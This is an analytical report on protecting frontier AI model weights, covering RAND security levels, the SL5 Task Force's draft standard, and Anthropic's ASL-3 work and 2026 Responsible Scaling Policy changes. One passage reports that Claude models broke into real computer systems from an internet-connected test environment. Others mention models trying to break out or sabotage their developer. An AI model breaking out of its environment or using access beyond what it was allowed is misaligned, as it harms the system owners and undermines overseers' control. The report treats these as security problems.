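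The threshold gave Anthropic a reason to change how people across the company logged in, installed software and reviewed code, and to finish those changes before a particular release. It is hard to tell how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway, because its model weights were worth a great deal of money, and rivals and criminals had reasons to steal them whether or not the model could help someone make weapons.

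The case offers limited evidence about later upgrades because of the kind of work it involved. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its controls were practices that other security-conscious organisations already followed. A company can introduce software allowlists, signed code and two-person approval by changing its software and routines. The slow measures mostly defend against states that target a developer and against insiders with privileged access, and ASL-3 excluded both. The outbound limits came closest to that harder work, since RAND places hardware-enforced limits at SL4, but they were also the part Anthropic described as preliminary.

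Anthropic had planned less far ahead for ASL-4 than for ASL-3. In 2023 it had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, but it dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neatly separated levels. By May it had set the thresholds that would require ASL-4 and had concluded that Opus 4 did not need it. But it had no list of ASL-4 security measures to start building from, whereas it had published an appendix of ASL-3 measures 20 months before it needed them.

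## The case for hardening now, to a fixed date

Anthropic's ASL-3 upgrade did not cover the attackers that are hardest to stop, the intelligence services of the leading cyber powers. Several critics have argued since early 2024 that developers should already be building protection against these services, whatever their models' current capabilities. The critics mostly agree that developers will eventually need RAND's SL5, but they are much less definite about when.

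### What the critics ask for

Jeffrey Ladish worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI. In a February 2024 talk, published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he argued that leading AI companies will become priority targets for the most capable states, and that only SL5 is meant for that situation. He cited RAND's estimate that some of the research could take five years, and guessed that the whole effort would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. He called for people and money immediately but set no deadline. RAND didn't set one either, though it wrote that if AI improved rapidly, adequate security would need investments "starting today".

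Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed two timetables in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He wanted model weights to be safe from any state by the time companies built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most knowledge work at least as well as people. He thought they could build it around 2027. He wanted companies to protect their research methods immediately, because he expected the key breakthroughs to leak to China within 12 to 24 months. His proposed measures included isolated data centres guarded like military bases, secure rooms for all research staff and government vetting.

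Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, reviewed the security plans of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the plans amounted to SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful models. He thought companies would need SL5 by the time AI helped them as much as making their employees work ten times faster would. But in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, he judged SL3 appropriate for the models of the time and opposed any company moving to SL5 alone. He asked companies to work towards being able to switch SL5 on, and gave no date.

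Lisa Thiergart came closest to giving a fixed date. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. In her talk *Security* (2025), she said the group wanted American companies to have the option of SL5 within three years, or by about May 2028, and that the infrastructure work should take only one to two years.

In 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* made a more modest proposal. Companies would meet roughly SL4, and only for models that they use internally and that are riskier than their best public model. Each company would set its own timetable and publish its progress.

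The critics have mostly argued for starting now, which is a weaker claim than that developers should meet a fixed date. Even Aschenbrenner's 2027 date was a forecast of when a capability would arrive, and if AGI slipped to 2032, his deadline for securing model weights would presumably slip too. The practical reason to fix a date is that without one, a company can truthfully say for years that it has started, and outsiders have no deadline to check its progress against.

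### The argument, step by step

The critics' main argument runs as follows:

1. Protection against state-level attackers takes years to build.
2. Models that those attackers would badly want may arrive sooner than that.
3. Nobody can undo a theft.
4. A developer that waits for a dangerous model before it starts building will therefore have to halt work on the model for years or risk losing it for good.

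The claim that the work takes years is well supported. An employee of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, writing in a personal capacity in *Implications of the AI security gap*, thought in 2025 that companies were at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5. Some of the hardware that RAND recommends did not exist, and companies would also have to change how their staff work.

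Anthropic's experience in 2026 also supports hardening now. In April, the company concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it made security a company-wide priority, ahead of research where necessary. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Despite doing this much in a few months, the company still did not claim in August that it could stop states that use novel attacks.

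We can only forecast whether dangerous models will arrive first. But on the critics' own figures, an early start would not have been enough. Five years from Ladish's talk is early 2029, about two years after Aschenbrenner expected AGI. Thiergart said in 2025 that the field was probably about three years late. If they are right, developers also have to speed up the security work, slow down model development or accept a period of exposure. Aschenbrenner expected a company in that position to choose between pressing ahead, which would hand its models to China, and waiting, at the risk of losing its lead.

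Waiting could be dangerous even if upgrades were quick, because an intruder may already be inside when a model reaches the threshold. Ladish said he expected that states had already stolen weights or other crucial secrets from AI companies. He pointed out that most targets in leaked NSA records have never come up publicly as victims of an attack. Someone who breaks in while a company is at SL2 might keep access through the upgrade by leaving a hidden way back in or recruiting an employee. To be confident of removing the intruder, the company might have to rebuild its systems from components it trusts, which takes longer than adding controls.

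Ladish offered no specific case of a state stealing a frontier model, so this remains only a plausible worry. It is also more a reason to start early than a reason to prefer dates, because a deadline three years away gives an intruder as much time as a threshold reached in three years.

Capability thresholds do little to protect research methods, because companies develop these methods before they train the models that use them. Even a perfect test of a finished model doesn't show whether someone has copied the ideas for the next one. Aschenbrenner thought that by the time of AGI, American companies' secrets could be as valuable to China as having 10 to 100 times more computing power.

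However, a company can start limiting who knows its methods without waiting for new buildings or chips. Aschenbrenner thought only dozens of people at a company need the details of any one breakthrough, and that they could be vetted and monitored closely. He noted that trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. The argument therefore strongly supports immediate limits on who knows what, but adds less to the case for the slowest SL5 measures.

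A threshold can also fail because nobody tests the model. Companies keep some internal versions without safety training and train others to bring out dangerous abilities. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that some of these never go through a formal assessment, so they cannot trigger an upgrade. A fixed date would cover them, but so would requiring at least a quick risk check for every internal model, which the article also recommends.

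### Where developers stand on RAND's scale

How much work remains depends on how secure the companies are now. None of the three leading developers publishes a RAND security level for itself, so the estimates come from outsiders and former employees. One estimate is from Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, which is a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

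| Source and date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | Most companies between SL2 and SL3 | His "informed guess" |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Google at the lowest level of its own scale, about SL1 | Google's published framework |
| Dean, April 2025, for December 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2; Google possibly at SL3 | Assumes about 1,000 employees work with the weights |
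| Thiergart, May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3; some far lower | Her own estimate |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap*, 2026 | About SL3, with some progress towards SL4 | The author's judgment, partly from company documents |
| Reviews reported by the *Financial Times*, December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Outside assessments, which Anthropic disputes |

The estimates for 2024 and 2025 no longer describe the companies' current security, but they still show the trend, which is about one level of improvement in nearly three years. At that rate SL5 is several years away, and the higher levels are harder to reach. The estimates are rough, however, and most of the people who made them want stronger security, which may make them pessimistic.

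Anthropic's risk reports are more recent and more detailed, although they don't use RAND's scale. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". According to a security blog's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report names the same ten main controls as the February report. Anthropic may have tightened them between the two reports, but outsiders can't tell because it redacted its caveats on six of the ten.

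Anthropic also gave reasons to expect security to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. As it makes legitimate access and distillation more difficult, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

By August, Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its strongest released one. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it would be extremely bad if Model 2 were stolen, and that Anthropic was still protecting its weights only to the ASL-3 standard.

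### The AI 2027 security forecast

Dean used RAND's five attacker classes but rated weights and research methods separately. A company is at level 3 for weights if it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an OC3 attacker who tries to steal them within two months. For methods, it has to keep the same attacker from getting more than one kilobyte of the ten most valuable kilobytes of the past month's research. The forecast for the leading American company was:

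| Date | Weights | Research methods |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Level 2 | Level 1 |
| December 2025 | Level 2 | Level 2 |
| December 2026 | Level 3 | Level 2 |
| April 2027 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| August 2027 | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| December 2027 | Level 5 | Level 5 |

Dean expected little progress on security in 2025, because Chinese open models were close behind, which made secrecy seem less valuable, and because companies benefited from giving many employees access to the weights. Dean expected AI to begin speeding up AI research noticeably in 2026. A lead would then be worth more, and companies would restrict the fast connections out of their data centres to protect it.

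In the scenario, China steals the leading American model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company get from level 3 to level 5 in about a year. Dean assumed that about 2,000 employees would have access to the most important research methods in December 2026, and that 20 of them would be leaking the methods to China. He based the starting rate of spies on the Manhattan Project. In his table, the methods reach level 5 by December 2027, but in his text they reach it in 2028, after the company has cut the group with access to about 100.

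Dean's forecast for weights has held up well so far. He expected level 3 in December 2026, and that month's reported reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below it. He was perhaps slightly optimistic, since his level 3 includes insiders with access to the weights and Anthropic's standard does not. He was also right that limiting outbound data was important, although Anthropic had begun doing so by May 2025. No comparable public measure exists for research methods.

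AI's effect on research may be a little behind the scenario. Dean assumed AI would double the leading company's rate of progress by December 2026. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thought in August that AI had not quite doubled the company's own rate of progress. AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, has also said its estimate for early 2025 was too high.

Nobody can yet check the boldest part of the forecast, the move from SL3 to SL5 in about twelve months. Dean relied partly on a poll at a security workshop in November 2024. Of the 27 people who answered, 15 doubted that the government could get a whole frontier development effort to SL5 in under six months, even with a budget of more than $100 billion, and six thought it could. In the same poll, 17 agreed that no company would reach SL5 for its weights without government help and either a legal requirement or strong legal incentives.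 Twenty-one agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's frontier weights before 2030. These were small groups who had chosen to attend security workshops, so the results are weak evidence about the wider field.

If Dean is right that SL5 takes twelve months, rather than the five years Ladish mentioned, the case for starting years ahead is weaker. But Dean's scenario relies on a huge government effort and help from superhuman AI, and the effort begins only after China has the weights.

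### The objection that any date is a guess

Someone who sets a date without knowing what models will be able to do may set it too early. Aschenbrenner, one of the critics, wrote in 2024 that securing weights did not yet matter much, because a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China without the methods behind it. If OpenAI had somehow reached SL5 that year, it would have spent heavily to protect a model that even he did not think was worth the trouble.

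Forecasts of AGI are little help in choosing a better date. Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner's 2027 forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) lists other forecasts, from Elon Musk's prediction of AGI by the end of 2026 to a survey of AI researchers that gave even odds by 2040. If SL5 takes five years to reach, the latest a company could start ranges from 2021 to 2035, depending on which forecast it believes.

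A fixed date can also be far too late. The scorecard reports that the typical expert forecast moved from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. A company that had based its deadline on the older forecast would have planned to finish decades after it needed the protection. It could guard against this by promising to upgrade on a date or at a threshold, whichever comes first. The deadline would then move forward if models improved quickly, but the company would still need to have started the slow work early enough to meet it.

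Combining the two rules doesn't stop companies from spending on security too early, a drawback Aschenbrenner accepted. He thought the government would eventually demand extreme security, and that a company would lose less research time by tightening gradually than by doing everything at once. He also argued that the United States would be better off if all its companies worked at 90 per cent of their speed than if they worked at full speed and lost everything to spies. Both arguments assume that models will become dangerous enough to need this protection, and if they don't, the companies will have slowed down unnecessarily.

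The hardest part of the objection to answer is that a developer may prepare for the wrong threat. Aschenbrenner expected secret methods to put a few American companies far ahead, so that good security would keep the most powerful AI out of China's hands. By mid-2026, according to the scorecard, the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. The scorecard concludes that locking down the labs "buys time, not denial". One reader replied that the open models were still far behind, and the small gap might partly result from the leaks Aschenbrenner predicted. The scorecard also cites the research group Epoch AI, which considers some advances by the Chinese company DeepSeek real innovations.

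If rivals can match a model within months, its stolen weights soon lose most of their value. But a few months could matter a great deal if the model can automate AI research, because the thief could use it to build better models. Aschenbrenner feared this kind of theft most. The spread of open models therefore weakens the case for giving every frontier model SL5 protection by a fixed date, but not the case for protecting a model that can automate research. A company would have to test for that ability, which means using a capability threshold.

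A deadline for SL5 might also do too little about tampering, because RAND designed its levels around theft. The Apollo employee pointed out that a company can tightly limit what leaves an isolated network, but has to let in large amounts of data to train its models. An attacker could hide something harmful in that data. The employee thought that once a company had reasonable security, sabotage would be much easier than stealing weights.

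Anthropic found another kind of gap in its 2026 effort. It had spent months on security but concentrated on its own systems and neglected the outside organisations that test its models. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems from a test environment that an outside organisation had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Nobody stole any weights, and Anthropic said its internal security had not contributed to the incidents.

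Some measures are useful whichever threat turns out to matter. Blocking outbound traffic by default, for instance, hinders both a spy copying weights and a model trying to break out. A developer can sensibly set an early date for measures like that, but doing so is a bigger gamble for an expensive measure that would help against only one kind of attacker.

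## The case for preparing slow measures now and switching them on later

A developer can reduce that gamble by splitting the upgrade in two. It starts now on the parts that take years, such as buildings and chips, and follows a schedule. It can hold back the rules that slow its staff down until a model is capable enough to require them. Supporters call this optionality, because the developer pays now for the ability to adopt very strict security and decides later whether to use it. Thiergart's target of about May 2028 was for having such an option.

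Preparing early leaves less work to do once the warning comes. If a company needs three years to reach SL5 and has already spent two and a half of them building and buying, six months' warning is enough.

### RAND's advice on the order of work

In 2024 RAND advised companies to complete one security level before spending much on the next, because costs rise steeply from level to level. It made an exception for companies that have to climb several levels within a few years. It advised them to identify the higher-level measures that take a long time to carry out, and to start on those while still working on the lower levels. For example, a company moving from SL2 to SL3 might already be talking to chipmakers about hardware it will need at SL5.

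RAND called SL5 "currently not possible" even though it had left out measures that needed novel research. Some of the products it wanted did not exist, such as a machine-learning version of the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses a secret key without letting anyone read it. Its experts also agreed overwhelmingly on the value of confidential computing, in which a chip shields data from the rest of the machine while processing it. RAND considered this feasible in the near term but not ready for production use in mid-2024. Companies can't switch on products that don't exist, so someone has to fund their development before any model requires them.

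### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the most detailed plan for this kind of preparation. The Task Force published it in March, updated it on 4 June and still treats it as a first version. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and argues that they have to start now to keep that possible, so it began with the measures that a company must plan years ahead.

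The Task Force wrote the draft as an overlay on a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The catalogue leaves many details for each organisation to decide, and an overlay fills them in for a particular purpose. For instance, NIST lets each organisation choose how often to rescreen staff, while the Task Force sets the interval at 18 months for the least sensitive jobs and 13 months for the most sensitive. A company that met all 43 controls in the draft would still fall short of SL5, because the Task Force has left most ordinary high-security controls for later versions.

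Under the draft, a company does its most sensitive work in a sealed building, or part of one, that the Task Force calls a Red Zone. The SL5 Network runs inside the Red Zone and has no connection to outside networks. It contains the Weight Enclaves, isolated sub-networks that hold the protected weights and the machines that work on them directly. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and a hardware limit caps how fast data can leave it. Only tested and signed programs may run in an enclave. Researchers, and AI systems that write and run their own experiments, can try unreviewed code elsewhere on the SL5 Network, but only on confined machines with few permissions.

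The Task Force has also set a target for how long the switch should take, but the figure differs between two pages from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosted the group. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months from the decision, while the profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three months. Anthropic had 87 days' notice before releasing Claude Opus 4. With that much notice, a company that needed one month to activate SL5 would finish in time, but one that needed six months would be about three months late.

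Without a special effort, the institute thought it likely that AI would reach the thresholds for automated research before anyone achieved SL5.

### Why the slow parts are slow

**Secure buildings.** Red Zones follow the US intelligence community's rules for SCIFs, the rooms where staff handle its most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling have to form a continuous barrier, with sound insulation and normally no windows. The company also has to shield the space, because computers give off faint radio signals from which a spy can recover data. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, current standards rarely recommend enough protection against these signals outside classified settings, so few ordinary data centres are likely to have it.

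The draft gives no construction time. The best-documented delay for a new site is getting electricity. Morstyn, Zhou and Whitfield report in *Multiscale Grid Intelligence to Fight AI Data Centre Grid Defection* that a new data centre in the United States or Europe can now wait more than five years for a grid connection. This delay limits what a company can do by 2029, although security does not cause it. A company that applied for a connection when the draft came out could be waiting until 2031. To meet the Task Force's date, it would probably have to adapt a site that already has power, change the design of one under construction, or generate its own electricity.

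Commercial AI equipment can at least run in buildings of this type. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos will run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside SCIF-accredited data centres. Their customers are US intelligence and defence agencies, however, and the plan gives little indication of how long a developer would need to build such a space for training a frontier model.

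**Isolated networks and weight enclaves.** A company can buy network equipment fairly quickly, but reorganising the work takes longer. The company has to decide which jobs, such as training and fine-tuning, need direct access to the weights, and rebuild its tools so that everything else can happen outside the enclave. Researchers can no longer write and test code interactively next to the weights. All data from outside has to wait in a physically separate area while the company screens it for hidden attacks. The draft gives no lead time for any of this. Anthropic included a prototype isolated network in its dated goals for 2026.

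The cap on outbound data shows how much daily work would have to change. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and the company wants copying them over the network to take at least a year. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the cap would be roughly half a megabit per second. At four bytes per token, that allows about 16,000 tokens a second, which all the company's researchers and their AI agents would have to share. The Task Force suggests saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. The cap also depends on the weights being far larger than the outputs people need, so it would protect a small model less well.

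**Security features in AI chips.** The Task Force wants chips that can prove their identity, reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed, encrypt the data passing between them and stop the host computer from reading their memory. Designers have to include these features before tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory, so a buyer who asks for them afterwards has to wait for a later chip.

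AMD's Helios system, a rack of 72 AI processors, gives a rough idea of that wait. According to the market research firm ABI Research, AMD unveiled Helios in 2025, planned to ship engineering samples in the second half of 2026 and expected mass production from the second quarter of 2027. That is about two years from the unveiling, and AMD must have started the design earlier. At the same pace, a system with the Task Force's features unveiled at the end of 2026 would enter mass production around the end of 2028. Some chips already support forms of confidential computing, which may shorten the work, but the Task Force still lists the availability of suitable chips as an open question.

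Governments can vet staff using investigative powers and records that private companies lack. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart called the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry, though she gave no figure. She also said that a very high proportion of the companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and that some of them would be hard to replace. The Task Force therefore proposes its own scheme, with five levels of sensitivity and a disclosure form modelled on the US government's. The draft does not estimate how long a check would take.

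AI companies might save time by adapting technology control plans. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that firms in other sectors have long used these plans to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. The plans would give AI companies a template for deciding who may see what, but it is less clear that they would catch an employee whom a foreign intelligence service had recruited.

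**Supply chains.** An attacker may tamper with equipment before the developer receives it. Thiergart thought there was no time to move the supply chain to the United States, so companies would need other controls to make up for parts they could not fully trust. The draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware and tests on a sample of AI chips before a company accepts a delivery. It also notes that the US government's Trusted Foundry programme, a source of vetted chips, is open to private companies only when they are working on government contracts.

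The only estimate of how long this work would take is loose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that rival governments might need years of collaboration before they could all trust the hardware in a data centre. A single company's task is easier because it only has to satisfy itself. The paper also raises the possibility that several layers of standard security could be enough even if the chips are insecure.

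### What a company has to decide before it builds

A company that plans to open a data centre in early 2029 may not yet know whether it will need SL5 there. It has to settle some features before construction, because adding them later would mean moving out the computers and reopening walls. It can leave others until a model comes close to a threshold.

| Part of the data centre | Settle before construction | Add or tighten later |
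|---|---|---|
| Site | Space for fences and controlled ground around the building | More guards and patrols |
| Walls, floor and ceiling | Continuous enclosure; radio shielding | Shielded racks, if the hall has room for them |
| Power and cooling | Dedicated power conditioning; protected openings for pipes and ducts | Closer monitoring |
| Entrances | Space for entry chambers with two interlocking doors | Stricter identity checks; a rule that nobody enters alone |
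| Network | Space for weight enclaves and data screening; routes for protected cables | Encryption devices; a lower cap on outbound data |
| Chips | Security features, agreed with the chipmaker before tapeout | Activation of those features |

The division between early and late measures is partly a matter of judgment, because the Task Force does not sort every measure into one or the other. It does say that builders should design the shielding into the construction as far as practicable, and that companies should consider the outer perimeter when they choose a site.

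If the company builds the shielding, it can keep the outbound cap high and let its staff work almost normally until a model requires SL5. If it leaves the shielding out to save money and a model crosses the threshold in 2030, it may have to empty halls full of working chips before builders can start installing it.

Even a company that wants to prepare can't yet be sure what to build. The Task Force has not settled whether a weight enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A separate rack could wait, but the company would have to plan for a separate building from the start. The construction rules are also still changing. The agenda of a July 2026 workshop, published by NIST (2026), lists a talk on "AI705", a new overlay that adapts the SCIF rules to frontier AI data centres. A company that starts building now may therefore have to leave spare space or alter the building later.

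### Nevo's national sprint

Nevo criticised the companies' requirements and also proposed, in 2025, that the US government develop much of what companies would need for SL5. The White House would coordinate the work across agencies over two to three years. The aim was to make SL5 available without requiring anyone to use it immediately. Agencies could apply the new tools to models they received from companies, or companies could use the tools themselves.

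Much of the programme deals with problems that a single company would struggle to solve. Nevo wanted the government to share technology for resisting tampering, some of which it has kept to itself, and to map the supply chain for AI hardware. The government might also stockpile critical components, as it does with oil. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using previously unknown flaws, physical break-ins and employees' credentials.

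Nevo planned the buildings in stages. The government would first study whether it could convert existing sites and what a new one would require. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then support small pilot facilities that could run finished models but not carry out pretraining, the largest stage of training. Staff could test equipment and learn procedures there. In an emergency, the facilities could also house a model that turned out, after training, to need SL5.

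Full-scale facilities would follow if the pilots succeeded. Nevo estimated that these facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them through partnerships with companies, much as it runs the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

Nevo argued that creating the option does not in itself slow AI progress. That is plausible for researchers' daily work, since they would not have to follow the strictest rules yet. It is less clearly true of money and engineers, because a developer would have to pay for any building that must exist before the rules take effect. The pilots would be much cheaper. A company could move a finished model into one, but it would still have to train the successor under weaker security or stop training.

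The government has since made more visible progress on standards than on buildings. NIST is developing standards for secure AI data centres because the administration's AI Action Plan calls for them. At its July workshop, Thiergart was due to present the SL5 draft, and RAND a separate standard for SL3. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft published later that month, compares AI data centres with traditional supercomputing sites and looks for gaps in their security. Such documents can settle specifications that builders need, but they do not provide a facility for testing them.

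### Whether the switch would work

No frontier developer has yet moved to SL5, whether in six months or longer. A recruitment page from the research training programme MATS, *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, describes the Task Force's plan to build a prototype SL5 data centre with frontier developers within the year. The group also wants to measure how productive researchers are when they work on an isolated network. These trials could show whether the equipment works and which tasks become impractical. But a trial with a small team in a mock facility would provide less evidence about moving a whole company, where thousands of people may depend on tools that nobody has rebuilt for the new network.

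Switching on SL5 could also interrupt sales. The SL5 Network in the draft has no publicly accessible systems and no outside connections, and the Task Force describes its goal as protecting developers' core internal operations. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could keep running models at SL5 at all. RAND's version of SL5 made an exception for production use, but RAND also said that companies needed more research to serve customers at that level. If switching on SL5 means withdrawing the best model from the market, a company will have a strong reason to delay, however well it has prepared.

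Preparations may also decay if they go unused. People with the most sensitive jobs need new checks every 13 months, so a company that stays ready for three years has to rescreen each of them twice. Some of those people will leave, and others will forget procedures they never use. Chips age faster than buildings, and a hall designed for the power and cooling needs of one generation of chips may not suit the next. Staying ready would therefore be a continuing expense, because the company would have to keep buying secure hardware and practising the switch.

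A company might keep the facility useful in the meantime by running it under ordinary rules. But with looser controls on visitors and equipment, a spy would have years to hide a device or corrupt a machine, and the company would have to inspect the whole facility before it could rely on the stricter rules. Some protections, such as control over who enters and what equipment they bring, probably have to apply from the day construction starts. The more of these a developer adopts early, the closer its plan comes to upgrading security by a fixed date.

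The later version of the draft still leaves two problems open. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* calls vetting for the most sensitive jobs an active area of research and offers two possible routes. A formal partnership with the government would provide the strongest assurance, but it needs the government's agreement and perhaps new legal powers. Companies could use the Task Force's own scheme without the government, but the Task Force does not know whether private vetting is good enough for SL5. The Task Force is also unsure how far companies can monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. If solving these problems requires new legislation, a company can't count on getting it within six months of a decision.

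The other problem is training at more than one site. The draft does not let a company connect weight enclaves in different facilities directly, and anything too large for the outbound cap has to travel on encrypted disks. At the half-megabit cap in the earlier example, sending one copy of the weights to a second site over the network would take a year, and a training run spread over several sites has to exchange large amounts of data throughout. The SL5 Task Force considered allowing faster links behind several encryption devices in series, but it says in *Open Questions* that it does not know whether even those could withstand a state-level attacker. It also says that relying on disks might rule out distributed training altogether. A developer needs the answer before it decides whether to build one very large site or several smaller ones.

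## Anthropic's dated security goals of 2026

Anthropic spent part of 2026 on the kind of preparation that the SL5 Task Force recommends, and set public deadlines for it. The deadlines are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety and security goals that it introduced when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. In that rewrite, Anthropic kept its capability thresholds but stopped promising to have the matching security in place when a model reached them.

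### What changed in February

Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic could not train or release a model without the security that the model's threshold required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains that rule. For each threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself and what the company recommends to every frontier developer. Anthropic says the recommendations are what the industry needs to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, but that it cannot commit to following them on its own.

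| What the model can do | Required by RSP 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan since February 2026 | Recommended to all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with a basic technical background to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help to develop new chemical or biological weapons | ASL-4 expected, for a similar threshold | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider range of uses | Roughly SL4 |
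| Automate or dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 | Research projects on extreme security; monitoring of AI development | Roughly SL4, plus protection against insiders with full access |

For known weapons, Anthropic already protects its model weights better than it asks other developers to, but it promises less than it recommends for new weapons and automated research. Another threshold covers AI systems that could sabotage the company they work in, and its measures are mostly testing and monitoring the models. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the policy.

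It also removed the lower of its two thresholds for AI research, the ability to do a junior researcher's job. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach that threshold, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence. The removal did not affect the security of the weights, since a model at that level needed only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had. But the company no longer has to explain in writing how it has dealt with the risk that such a model pursues goals of its own.

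### What became of the ASL-4 promise

Anthropic has dropped ASL-4, the state-level protection it had promised for models able to double the pace of AI progress. The nearest equivalent is its recommendation that all frontier developers reach roughly SL4 at this threshold. Anthropic itself promises to fund and complete research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, monitor its AI development closely, test its models and safeguards, and publish risk reports. Keeping these promises would not guarantee that it could stop a state from stealing the model.

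Even the recommendation may be too weak for its purpose. Anthropic wants developers to make a strong argument that theft of the weights would not significantly help anyone, including teams backed by the leading states, cause a catastrophe. But SL4 protects only against those states' standard operations, and a model that can automate AI research would be an obvious target for a top-priority operation. Anthropic allows for this by saying the security level should depend on the strongest plausible attackers. It excludes attackers bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, who would not have to treat one another as threats, so developers could need less security if governments agreed on such a regime.

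The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps the same division between plans and recommendations. In the versions in between, Anthropic mostly adjusted what counts as reaching a threshold. In May it redefined the threshold for new weapons. A model now reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

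Anthropic found the threshold for automated research harder to define. In February, it kept its earlier test of two years' progress in one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do, not in how much work researchers get through. Since July, it has considered the threshold met in either of two situations:

- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
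- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, probably because AI is doing the research, and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

The threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down by as much.

In November, Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of 10 November in which the company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on its observations of current ones. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have needed state-level protection before training a model with this ability, unless it invoked its exception for less careful competitors. Under the current policy, it must continue its research projects, monitoring, testing and reports.

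### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company that stops while its competitors carry on may lose its influence without making the world safer. It also thought that listing controls for models that did not exist yet had been too rigid. Williams and Freund summarise a more practical reason given by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Developing the ASL-3 protections had taken a great deal of effort, and Karnofsky did not think that standards as high as SL5 were currently possible. If he is right, Anthropic could have kept an unconditional promise to reach SL5 only by stopping work on its models.

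Anthropic wanted to keep one benefit of the old policy. It believes the ASL-3 requirement acted as a "forcing function" that made departments with other priorities cooperate and finish the required work. Anthropic hopes that public goals with dates will do the same. It calls them "not hard commitments" but goals against which it will openly grade its progress, and says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot deliver.

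The roadmap improves on the vague ASL-4 promise in one respect, by giving staff specific projects to start before any model needs the results. But the published goals do not include reaching SL4, or any other RAND level, by a certain date. Except in a few situations that depend on its competitors, Anthropic no longer promises state-level security at a threshold and has not set a date for it either.

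### The goals and their results

Anthropic set its first goals on 19 February 2026. The table shows those that concern the security of its models and research. Other goals on the roadmap deal with misuse by customers, the models' own behaviour and public policy.

| Goal | Original deadline | Changes | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three exploratory security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Two projects under way by 2 April |
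| Study isolated networks, including the components needed and their likely cost and timing | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
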